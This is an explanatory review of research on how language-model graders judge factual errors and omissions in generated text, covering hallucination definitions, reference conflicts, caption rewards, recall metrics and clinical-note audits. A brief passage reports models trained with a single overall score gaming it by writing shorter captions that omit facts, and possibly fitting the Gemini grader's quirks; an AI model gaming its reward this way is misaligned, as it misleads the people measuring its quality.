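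They then had GPT-5-mini label the same answers under each definition. They wrote short and detailed instructions for both definitions, because longer instructions might also change the results.

| Instructions | Answers labeled as hallucinations | Correct answers flagged (false-alarm rate) | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, short | 73% | 53% | 3% |
| Strict, detailed | 78% | 64% | 4% |
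| Lenient, short | 44% | 12% | 17% |
| Lenient, detailed | 44% | 11% | 15% |

The annotator labeled 45% of the answers as hallucinations. Switching from the strict to the lenient definition changed 30% of GPT-5-mini's labels with short instructions and 34% with detailed ones. Switching between short and detailed instructions changed only 10% under the strict definition and 4% under the lenient one.

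The false alarms count as grading errors only by the lenient standard that the annotator used. Nobody labeled the answers by the strict standard, so the study can't show how accurately GPT-5-mini applied it. It does show that strict labels are a poor measure of whether these answers are true. When the researchers deleted the added details from answers and repeated the strict grading, the false-alarm rate fell from 53% to 23%, so additions caused more than half of the false alarms.

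The lenient instructions tell the grader to distinguish between information that is absent from the reference and information that contradicts it. Graders vary in how much they need this rule. The annotator found no hallucinations in 147 of Mistral-7B's answers. GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of these under the short strict instructions and 40 under the detailed lenient ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 and 24. GPT-5.4 seems to have applied the strict definition literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 apparently accepted many true additions even though the instructions told it not to use outside knowledge. Evaluators therefore still have to test whether a grader follows the definition they choose.

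The lenient definition also made GPT-5-mini miss more hallucinations. One likely reason is that its instructions didn't include a search step, so it had to recognize false details from memory. The three best graders also disagreed with the annotator more often on longer answers, from 4% to 5% of the shortest answers to 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. The researchers limited even the longest answers to about a paragraph, so the results may understate how hard it is to label a long report.

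### Graders that overrule the reference

When a model grades leniently without a search, it must use its own knowledge to judge statements absent from the reference, but follow the reference on everything the reference covers. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model graders can follow a reference that conflicts with their own knowledge.

The researchers took questions from four public sets and replaced the correct reference answers with incorrect ones. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement was another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and a random one was someone unconnected with football. For each question, they also wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The graders had to accept whichever answer matched the reference they saw and reject the other.

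The table shows accuracy on science questions, where most graders did worst. Scores with the original reference can differ between the two tests because graders had to reject an unrelated answer in the first and a plausible one in the second.

| Grader | Random test: original reference | Random test: replacement | Plausible test: original reference | Plausible test: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
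| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the answers that conflicted with the reference.

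Several results suggest that the graders were relying on prior knowledge. They followed a replacement less often when it was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and they had less trouble with facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. On the science questions with random replacements, stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 49 to 34 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points.

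Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists in larger models, but it barely affected their newest grader, GPT-5, which lost less than three points on every set of questions. The version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason before answering also did much better than the ordinary version. The study gives good reason to distrust scores from older graders, but less reason to distrust those from current ones.

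It also matters whether the grader or the reference is right. If a grader overrules an outdated reference, its verdict may be truer, but the score no longer measures agreement with the reference. Overruling a correct reference is worse, and one part of the study suggests that this was uncommon. The researchers selected questions that the grader had answered differently from the original reference, then used the grader's answer as the replacement reference. Accuracy was almost the same with either reference. The graders therefore seem to have followed the original reference about as well as one that agreed with them, perhaps because they were less confident in these answers.

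### Checking each difference against the source

A grader with access to the source has better evidence than either its memory or the reference text. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) gives the grader this access for image captions, where the image is the source and another caption of it is the reference text.

To evaluate captions, the researchers used 160 images with captions written by people. The model grader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, first compares the generated caption with the human one and lists every contradiction, addition and missing fact. It then checks each addition, and the generated caption's side of each contradiction, against the image and marks each as verified, false or ambiguous. A fixed rule turns these labels into a count of errors and a separate count of missing facts.

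The table applies the rule to an invented photograph of a café.

| Difference | What the image shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: four chairs instead of three | Three chairs | Error |
| Contradiction: a green awning instead of a blue one | A green awning | No error |
| Addition: a bicycle by the door | A bicycle | No error |
| Addition: a dog under the table | No dog | Error |
| Addition: tea in the cup | Impossible to tell | No error |
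| Missing: the menu board | Not checked | Missing fact |

This caption has two errors and one missing fact. If it were compared only with the human caption, all five contradictions and additions would be errors under the strict definition. Three would be errors under the lenient one, because the green awning contradicts the human caption. The image shows that the human caption is wrong about the awning. The procedure doesn't check missing facts against the image, so if a human caption mentions something that isn't there, a model that correctly leaves it out is still marked as missing a fact.

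The developers don't count ambiguous statements as errors, and they call this conservative. If the grader can't tell from the image whether the cup contains tea, calling the statement false would be a guess. But the rule also excludes guesses about anything too small, dark or blurred to check, so the error count is a lower bound on unsupported statements. Reporting the number of ambiguous statements next to the number of errors would show how much the rule could affect the count.

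The opposite problem is a caption that hedges about things the image shows clearly, such as "possibly three chairs". In training, the grader treats this as an error. The developers also reduce a caption's score by about 10% for each hedging phrase beyond one per 90 words. Without this penalty, hedging phrases per 100 words rose from 0.89 to 1.75.

The human caption was useful even though the grader treated the image as the final authority. When the grader checked the same captions without it, the average number of errors found per caption fell from 1.52 to 0.97, and the average number of missing facts found fell from 0.80 to 0.44. A reference text apparently helps a grader notice what to check, though this comparison alone can't rule out that some of the extra errors were false alarms.

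### Using the differences to train a model

*ClaimDiff-RL* also turns the comparison into a training reward. People would be too slow to write the references for this, so Gemini writes them. The grader lists the differences between the two captions and records the errors on each side, including omissions. Style errors have a weight of 1, omissions 1.25 and false statements 1.6. The main reward is:

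reward = 1/2 − (E − E′) / (2 × 1.6 × D)

E is the total weight of the errors in the model's caption, E′ is the total for the reference caption, and D is the number of differences between the captions. Suppose D is 5, the model's caption has one false statement and one omission, and the reference caption has one false statement. Then E is 2.85, E′ is 1.6, and the reward is 0.5 − (2.85 − 1.6)/16, or about 0.42. Adding a true statement that the reference caption lacks can raise the reward, because the grader may record an omission in the reference caption.

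The developers tried three sets of weights and measured the results on the 160 images, without the penalty for hedging:

| Weights for style errors, omissions and false statements | Errors per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier penalties for false statements reduced errors but increased omissions. Counting the two separately lets a developer see this tradeoff and choose weights that suit the use.

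The developers also trained versions using a single overall score from 0 to 10 as the reward. Those models made fewer errors partly by writing shorter captions that left out more. On a public test of caption content, the model had an average F1 of 69.5 before this training. Training with the overall score lowered it to 67.9 when the grader saw a reference caption and 65.8 when it didn't. Training with the main difference-based reward raised it to 71.5.

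The error counts are less certain than the result on the public test. Three experts reviewed about 300 of Gemini's labels and found 87% correct, but they reviewed only what Gemini had labeled, so they couldn't measure how many errors it had missed. Gemini also supplied the training rewards, so the models may have learned to score well with Gemini in particular. A second grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with Gemini only moderately. Their counts for individual captions had a correlation of 0.54 for errors and 0.33 for missing facts.

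### One standard for errors and another for completeness

The evaluation on the 160 images is a compromise between the two definitions. It checks for errors against the source and for omissions against the reference text. In the consultation example, this gives a precision of 8/10 and a recall of 5/8. Mentioning the patient's job no longer counts as an error, but it doesn't make up for leaving out the penicillin allergy.

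Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) proposed PARENT, an early form of this compromise, in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*. It grades short biographies that programs write from tables of facts. Of the automatically collected reference texts, 62% contained information that wasn't in the tables, so a program working only from a table could not fairly be expected to match them.

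PARENT compares phrases of one to four words. In its simpler version, each phrase has a support value, w, which is the share of its words that appear in the table. Precision and recall then use different rules:

- For precision, a phrase in the answer earns full credit if it is in the reference text and earns w if it isn't.
- For recall, each phrase in the reference text counts in proportion to w, so a phrase without any support in the table doesn't count at all.

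Recall also includes the share of the table's contents that the answer covers. The final score combines precision and recall in an F-measure.

In one example, the table lists Michael Dahlquist as a drummer born in Seattle, Washington. The reference text says he drummed in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the table doesn't include. All three candidate sentences include his dates of birth and death. Dhingra and colleagues compared PARENT with BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count only phrases shared with the reference text.

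| What the sentence says | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drummer in the California band Grateful Dead (false) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first, and ROUGE ranks the most informative sentence last. PARENT ranks the sentences correctly because it gives credit for "Washington", which is in the table, and does not penalize leaving out "Silkworm".

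To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human choices between pairs of sentences. Its scores for the programs had an average correlation of 0.84 with human preferences, compared with 0.48 for BLEU and −0.03 for ROUGE. Without the support values, PARENT's correlation fell to 0.17. PARENT was much less reliable for single comparisons, matching the human choice on about 60% of pairs, when guessing would match 50%.

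People were instructed to count anything absent from the table against a sentence, even if it was true. The results therefore support using PARENT when the strict definition is applied to a source. People preferred the best program's sentences to the reference texts, as one would expect if the references often contained information absent from the tables.

Matching words is a crude way to check support, because a sentence that gave Dahlquist's place of death as his birthplace could still contain only words from the table. PARENT also gives full credit for repeating an unsupported phrase from the reference text. Dhingra and colleagues thought this was safe because a program was unlikely to produce "Silkworm" unless it was in the table. A current language model might produce the band's name from its training data, and PARENT would then give it credit even though the source doesn't support it.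 Newer graders can avoid both problems by checking the meaning of each statement against the source alone.

Even under the compromise, the grader must decide how to treat statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Counting them as errors is reasonable if the source is a transcript or table that contains everything the answer may use. If the source is a few search results, a fact's absence may only mean that the results are incomplete, so the grader should record the statement as unresolved, not as an error.

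## Whether a reference list can be complete

A reference list can be too incomplete to show what an answer leaves out, because a fact that nobody put on the list can't be counted as an omission. Search results can similarly contain too little information to settle whether a statement is true.

In the consultation example, recall is 5/8, or 0.63. If the doctor had also listed the patient's lack of fever, which the model's summary mentions, recall would be 6/9, or 0.67. If the doctor had instead added an item that the summary left out, recall would be 5/9, or 0.56. An incomplete list can therefore make an answer look worse than it is if the answer covers the missing items more often than the listed ones, or better if it covers them less often.

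Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to identify a definite set of facts that an answer should include. Evaluators still need a list of facts to measure completeness against, so they choose a procedure for building one, and that choice affects which facts the list omits.

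### Pooling expert texts

A list taken from one expert's text reflects that person's choices about what to include. Pooling several texts helps, and the Pyramid method needed at least five texts for stable scores. But experts with the same training may all leave out the same things.

Comparing the texts can give an estimate of how many items are missing from all of them. The method comes from counting wild animals, and the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains it with fish. A researcher marks seven fish and releases them. If 40% of the next day's catch is marked, the seven were probably about 40% of the population, which gives a total of about 17.

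Suppose two doctors list 8 and 10 items from the same consultation, with 5 in common. Half of the second doctor's items are on the first doctor's list, so that list probably holds half of all the items, and the total is about 16. The two lists together contain 13 different items, so about 3 are missing from both, though this method can't identify them. The estimate assumes that the doctors choose independently and that every item is equally easy to think of. If both tend to list the obvious items, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The survey notes that the estimate can also be too high when one contributor adds many entries at once. In tests on Wikidata, a public database, estimates of this kind approached the true number for five of eight categories.

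### Retrieving documents

Another approach is to take the list from documents about the question. Dejl and colleagues assume that a chosen set of documents contains all the key information. In one version of their method, a language model extracts the facts from the documents, discards those that have little to do with the question, and checks which of the rest the answer implies. If the documents disagree, both claims go on the list, so an answer that gives only one of them loses credit.

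This approach depends on the search rather than on one person's memory. The list will favour whatever the retrieved pages discuss at length, and it will miss any fact that none of them mentions. The processing can lose facts too. *RAVine* (2025) warns that when a method repeatedly updates a fixed-size list, new items can overwrite important earlier ones.

Documents also contain many facts that no answer needs. *Beyond Precision*, by Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, handles this by weighting the facts. After a language model has extracted short facts from the retrieved documents, a program groups near-duplicates and keeps one fact from each group. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The ratings give each fact a weight:

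importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts on the list

The values of α and β set how much each rating matters. The program ranks the facts by importance and can cut the list at a fixed length or a minimum score.

Suppose α and β are both 1, and a model gives the dose and the penicillin allergy the top rating on both scales and the other six items in the consultation a 3 on both. The dose and the allergy then each have an importance of 2, and the other items each have an importance of 1. The generated summary covers only five of the six minor items, so its weighted recall is 5/10, while its plain recall is 5/8.

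The weights reduce the effect of trivial facts on the list, but they can't add missing ones. The two ratings also overlap more than the formula suggests, because the model's instructions describe salience as importance for answering the question. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) applies importance weights to precision instead.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, on questions from LongFact and on LongForm, a set of prompts based on existing documents. These are the results with every fact weighted equally:

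| Model | Biographies: precision | Recall | LongFact: precision | Recall | LongForm: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 5.0% | 35.9% | 30.3% | 22.7% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 9.9% | 34.4% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3% | 3.0% | 36.5% | 34.7% | 20.1% | 4.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 4.8% | 35.5% | 37.9% | 20.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 9.1% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 33.4% | 7.2% |
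| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1% | 10.9% | 28.6% | 44.4% | 24.5% | 8.3% |

The abstract's claim that models do substantially better on precision than on recall holds for the biographies and LongForm, but not for LongFact. There, three of the six models have higher recall than precision, and the average recall (37%) is slightly higher than the average precision (35%). It is safer to conclude that the models covered the few most important facts better than the whole list, which Jafari and colleagues also found.

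### Low precision and thin evidence

The precision figures for biographies look too low to measure how many of the facts are true. GPT-4o mini scored 13%, but in 2023 human checkers for FActScore found support for 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies of the same 183 subjects. A newer model from the same company is unlikely to be so much worse.

Limited evidence is a more likely explanation. The average biography list had only 11.4 facts, while the models made 2.5 to 3.3 claims per listed fact, or roughly 28 to 38 per biography. If the retrieved passages contained only the listed facts, and each fact supported one claim, even a flawless biography would score only 30% to 40%. The passages probably contained more than the final list, so this is only a rough guide to how much a short source can limit precision.

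In all three sets, the passages neither supported nor contradicted most of the failed claims. Contradictions were most common in the biographies, so some of the claims were probably false. Min and colleagues define precision relative to a given source, and only a wider search could show how many of the unsupported claims were true.

Incomplete reference passages also distort recall. If the passages don't mention someone's best-known book, the grader marks the book as an unsupported claim in a biography that includes it and doesn't mark an omission in one that leaves it out.

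### Deriving aspects from the question

Evaluators can list the aspects of a question that an answer should discuss, instead of listing facts. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called ICAT, which splits the answer into claims, keeps those that a search supports, and has a language model match them to aspects. Coverage is the share of aspects with at least one supported claim. People can write the aspects, or a model can derive them from the question.

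Agreeing on a few aspects is easier than agreeing on dozens of facts, but a summary can cover an aspect and still omit a fact that belongs to it. If "medicines" were an aspect of the consultation, a correct statement about the patient's blood-pressure drug would cover it even if the summary left out her penicillin allergy.

ICAT's coverage scores on 50 questions had a correlation with human judgements of 0.49 when people had written the aspects and 0.50 when a model had. The researchers call this strong, but a correlation of 0.5 leaves most of the variation in human scores unexplained. The similarity of the two figures does suggest that model-written aspects work about as well as human ones for this purpose.

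They also warn that using similar models to write the aspects and the answers could inflate the scores. Their results don't show a clear effect. Llama-3-70B led GPT-4 in coverage by 0.003 with aspects written by Llama models and by 0.011 with human ones. But four models and 50 questions are too few to rule out an effect. *Insider Knowledge* raises the same concern about lists of facts, because a system under test may be able to reproduce items that a language model wrote. Measuring the distortion requires lists made without models, and these are scarce.

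ICAT's search step is another example of thin evidence. Using a web collection from 2009, it found support for 33% to 34% of the claims from each of four models, which ranged from GPT-4 to a model with 7 billion parameters. Because the models differ so much, their similar scores suggest that the collection or the checking limited the result.

### Pooling answers from models and people

In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built FactRBench, a test with two kinds of reference list. For 649 questions that people had asked language models, they collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, and kept every fact that a web search supported. For 447 questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, they extracted facts from at least two popular human answers. They excluded questions with too many acceptable answers, such as the ten best restaurants in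 Tokyo, because no reference list could be complete.

They tested 12 models. The table shows six of them, including all four that supplied facts.

| Model | Supplied facts | Recall of facts from models | Recall of facts from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 68.4% | 13.8% |
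| Mistral 123B | No | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 24B | No | 61.5% | 17.5% |

The four models that supplied facts had the four highest scores on the models' lists, but they ranked first, fifth, seventh and ninth on the human lists. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the four models' scores may be inflated. The two sets also contain different questions, which may explain part of the change in ranking.

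The drop in recall from the models' lists to the human ones is much larger than the differences between models. GPT-4o's precision fell by only four points, from 85% to 81%, so the Reddit questions don't seem to have been much harder to answer correctly. Liu and colleagues think recall fell because people's answers vary more than models' do. Neither recall figure is a good estimate of completeness. Models tend to give similar facts, so a list pooled from four of them covers what models usually say. A list pooled from forum answers includes people's asides, which an answer can leave out and still give the reader what they need.

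Liu and colleagues warn that facts missing from the lists could make recall too low. Missing facts could also make recall too high. If all four models leave out the same important fact, it won't be on the list, and no model will lose points for omitting it.

### Judging an entry and writing the list

Evaluators increasingly ask a language model to write the list. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested whether models can do this as well as they can judge single entries. They used four tasks:

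- **Words:** the model sees 15 words and lists those that fit a rule, such as containing a double letter.
- **Numbers:** the model sees a list of whole numbers and lists those that fit a rule, such as being divisible by 3.
- **Programs:** the model reads a description of a program and writes tests that should accept every correct version. The researchers run the tests on versions they know to be right or wrong.
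- **Synonyms:** the model lists every English word with a given meaning. The reference is WordNet, a dictionary database.

For comparison, they also showed the model one word, number or program at a time and asked whether it belonged. No model graded the results. The table gives F1 scores for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 versions they tested, with reasoning turned off.

| Task | 3B: writing | 3B: judging | 72B: writing | 72B: judging |
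|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Numbers | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Programs | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Synonyms | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

The larger model wrote better lists but still judged much better than it wrote. The first two tasks give the clearest evidence, because a simple rule decides every case and the model is given all the candidates. The synonym scores are less reliable because WordNet leaves out some real synonyms, so a model loses credit for listing them.

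Part of the gap comes from the format. The 14B model's F1 for words rose from 0.40 to 0.53 when it had to mark every word on the list as in or out, and to 0.76 when it judged the words one at a time. The models could interpret the rules correctly. When they wrote the rule as a short program instead of listing the words, the program's selections scored at least 0.98, even for the 3B model.

In the programming task, the tests that the Qwen models wrote accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs, mainly because the models worked out the wrong expected results or invented requirements. The models didn't forget entries, but their mistakes similarly led the tests to reject correct work.

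### Why missing entries survive review

A second reader can catch some kinds of mistakes in a list better than others. Chen and colleagues made two faulty versions of each of 240 correct synonym lists, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. They asked models to correct the lists. The last column shows how many words the models added to lists that were already correct.

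| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The 7B and 14B models caught 71% to 86% of the extra entries but restored only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. The 72B model restored more, but it also added far more words to lists that needed none.

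Chen and colleagues argue that this difference is inherent in reviewing, because a reviewer can ask whether each listed entry belongs but has nothing to ask about when an entry is missing. Suppose a list contains A and B, and the complete set is either A, B and C or A, B and D. A reviewer with perfect judgement who asks only about A and B will get the same answers in both cases. To find the missing entry, the reviewer has to think of C or D, which the list's author failed to do. Reviews that only remove entries can therefore make a list more accurate but not more complete.

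The argument applies when there are too many possible entries to check. A reviewer can go through a short transcript sentence by sentence, which is a strong reason to build lists from a source where one exists.

Seeing all the candidates doesn't guarantee a good review, though. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the word lists, along with the rule and all 15 candidates. It caught 94% of the extra words and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54%. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues couldn't distinguish its success at finding omissions from zero. That correction may subtract too much, because restoring a word required naming that exact word, while any addition to a correct list counted as a false alarm. Even so, a suggested addition from this reviewer was weak evidence that anything was missing.

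They also found more missing answers than wrong ones in real answer keys. In a set of 2,586 fill-in-the-blank school questions that had failed a quality check, an automatic evaluator attributed 316 failures to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. The evaluator repeated only a quarter of its failing verdicts on a second run over the same questions, so the ratio is only rough.

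Incomplete keys can also affect training. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to give one correct answer at a time, using either a complete key or one written by a model. On number questions, the model-written keys contained 93% of the correct answers, and accuracy was 1.9 percentage points lower than with the complete key. On synonyms, the model-written keys contained 51% of WordNet's answers, and accuracy was 18.5 points lower. The synonym result may overstate the harm, because WordNet was both the complete key and the scoring standard.

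### When reasoning closes the gap

All the writing scores so far come from models that answered without reasoning first. Chen and colleagues also tested two stronger models with reasoning turned on. The table shows how far F1 for writing fell below F1 for judging.

| Model | Words: no reasoning | Words: reasoning | Programs: no reasoning | Programs: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
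| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap for words, probably because the models could apply the rule to each candidate before writing the list. On programs, reasoning helped Opus but not GPT-5.1, whose apparent decline could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues didn't test reasoning on synonyms, which no rule generates. Most reference lists are more like the synonyms, since no rule generates the facts that belong in a biography either.

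Where there is no rule, a model can instead choose among candidates collected from several places. *Rubricon* (2026) fills gaps in a list of grading criteria with items from other lists for the same prompt. Its instructions forbid inventing new criteria, so anything that all the lists omit stays missing. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) pools criteria from five procedures, ranks them, and compares the result with an expert's list that the system never sees. It concludes that ranking the candidates limits the result more than generating them does. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' view of where the difficulty lies, but the tasks differ, and an expert's list can itself be incomplete.

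Pooling needs varied sources. When Chen and colleagues combined ten drafts from the same model, the drafts together contained at most 55% of the correct entries, and the lists the model filtered from them were no better overall than a single draft. Some human guidance may help. In *RubricBench* (2026), which compares model-written grading criteria with human ones, the method with the highest recall started from general criteria that people had chosen, though it still reached only 53.8%.

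Evaluators can also test a list on an answer they already know to be good. Chen and colleagues did this with the programming tests, discarding any set that rejected a known correct program. This reduced wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5% to 39% of the sets. If a good answer made many true and useful statements that matched nothing on a reference list, that would suggest the list is incomplete. Evaluators could add those statements, but the list would still lack any missing fact that the good answer also leaves out.

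## Why graders miss omissions more often than added errors

Even with a complete reference list, the grader has to notice which items the answer lacks. Many evaluations don't use a list and instead give a model grader the transcript and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. In the consultation example, a grader looking for errors can check the summary's "5 mg" against the transcript, but there are no words in the summary about the missing penicillin allergy for it to check.

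### Finding deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in about its simplest form. They deleted roughly a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), then gave a model the original and shortened versions together and asked it to list the missing lines. A simple program could do this perfectly. They scored the listed lines using F1.

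The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on, averaged 71.2%. Three models also did the opposite task and looked for lines that the researchers had added:

| Model | Poems: added lines | Poems: deleted lines | Code: added lines | Code: deleted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 73.5% | 97.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.5% | 30.2% | 92.1% | 31.3% |
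| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5% | 32.8% | 86.2% | 29.0% |

On average, the models scored 57 points lower on deleted lines than on added ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset and the models were told in the instructions that these lines were about Harry Potter characters. A model could find them by topic without comparing the two versions.

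Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which current language models combine information from different positions in a text. A deleted line leaves no position to attend to. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing, and the three models' average scores rose 16 to 22 points. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed how many lines were missing and where, which would help a person too. Even with every gap marked, GPT-4.1 mini scored only 52%, so noticing the gaps can't have been its only difficulty.

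Finding the missing lines became harder when there were fewer of them, especially in poems and number sequences. A good summary that lacks one important fact is closer to this harder case.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a slightly newer model, has largely solved the easier parts of the test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a project to make AI evaluations easier to reproduce, reran the test with this model, which scored about 99% on poems and 100% on number sequences. Its score on pull requests is hard to interpret because it was either 23% or 45%, depending on which version of the test program a coding agent had written. The top average on the leaderboard at the test's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, is still 71.2%.

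Fu and colleagues warned that high scores on their test wouldn't show that models can notice missing ideas. In the test, the lines that aren't removed are identical in both versions, but a summary rewords its source, and most of its omissions are appropriate.

### Doctors' notes as an answer key

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the harder task, in which graders read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note about it, then judge whether the note is faulty. This task matters for AI scribes, which draft such notes from recordings. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors.

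To test a grader on known omissions, Fox and colleagues needed complete notes from which they could remove facts. Evaluators often use clinicians' notes from two public collections of consultations as reference texts. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes with the consultation transcripts. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note, meaning one that could change how someone understood or treated the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one.

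More than half of the material discrepancies were missing facts. Others were errors or statements that left out the speaker's uncertainty, as when a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the note.

The 100% figure comes from a single model applying a strict standard, and the British notes are brief by design. The number of discrepancies per note is more informative. Even if the true number were half that, these notes would be poor reference texts for measuring completeness.

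### Building notes with known omissions

Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts, in four steps:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing any note. Three further model checks test whether the transcript supports each fact, whether the facts matter, and whether anything came from outside the transcript.
2. A model uses the list to correct the clinician's note, which produces a "clean" note.
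3. A model makes a second version with one planted fault. It removes a fact, adds a false one or alters one.
4. Models from different families check the result, and the researchers discard the pair if it fails.

The first step seems reliable. On consultations the team had written, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts people had listed. The second step was less successful, because 17 of the 98 corrected ("clean") notes still failed the strictest check.

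Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat facts. In the clean notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed the final check. The researchers also deliberately removed some facts only in part, to see whether what remained would affect the graders.

The finished set has 500 pairs, of which 495 are in the main test. In 202 of these, the second note has added or altered content. The other 293 have an omission. Of these, 150 remove a fact completely, 86 leave a fragment of it, and 57 leave a full restatement elsewhere in the note. There are only 112 clean notes because several pairs can share one.

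### Agreeing on which omissions matter

Fox and colleagues also wanted to know whether graders catch serious omissions more often than trivial ones, which requires a consistent rating of importance. They first had two models from the same family rate 171 points by how much it would matter if a note got each one wrong. The models agreed on 66% of the points, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.18. Of 52 points that one model called "supporting", the other called 37 "critical".

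The researchers then wrote a rubric with four steps that graders follow in order:

1. Would a competent doctor plausibly do something different because of the mistake? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the mistake remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk, such as an unrecorded allergy? If so, it is critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
4. If none of these apply, it is peripheral.

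If a grader is unsure between two ratings, it gives the lower one. With this rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 points. The models and most of the points had also changed, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. In a comparison closer to the original one, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

Consistent ratings aren't necessarily correct. The rubric raised the share of points that one model rated critical from 51% to 64%. An outside clinician applied it to 12 findings from a related audit, giving the same rating for nine and differing by one grade on the other three. That agreement is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Weighted measures of completeness, such as the one in *Beyond Precision*, need such ratings, and without written rules the ratings could depend heavily on which model produces them.

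### How well graders told the notes apart

Fox and colleagues' main measure is paired discrimination. The grader judges the flawed note and the clean one separately, and the researchers compare the two results:

paired discrimination = (pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + half of the ties) / all pairs

One design gave the flawed note a lower score in 27% of the omission pairs, the same score in 63%, and a higher score in the remaining 10%. Ties count as half, so its result was 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585, compared with 0.5 for a grader that guessed.

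In practice, nobody has a clean version to compare with, so the researchers also measured how often each grader flagged flawed notes and how often it wrongly flagged clean ones.

They tested eight designs, all using the same model without reasoning. The designs combine three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that nothing important is missing, whether to ask for a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or to ask eight times and combine the answers.

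| What the grader checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired: added or altered content | Paired: omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
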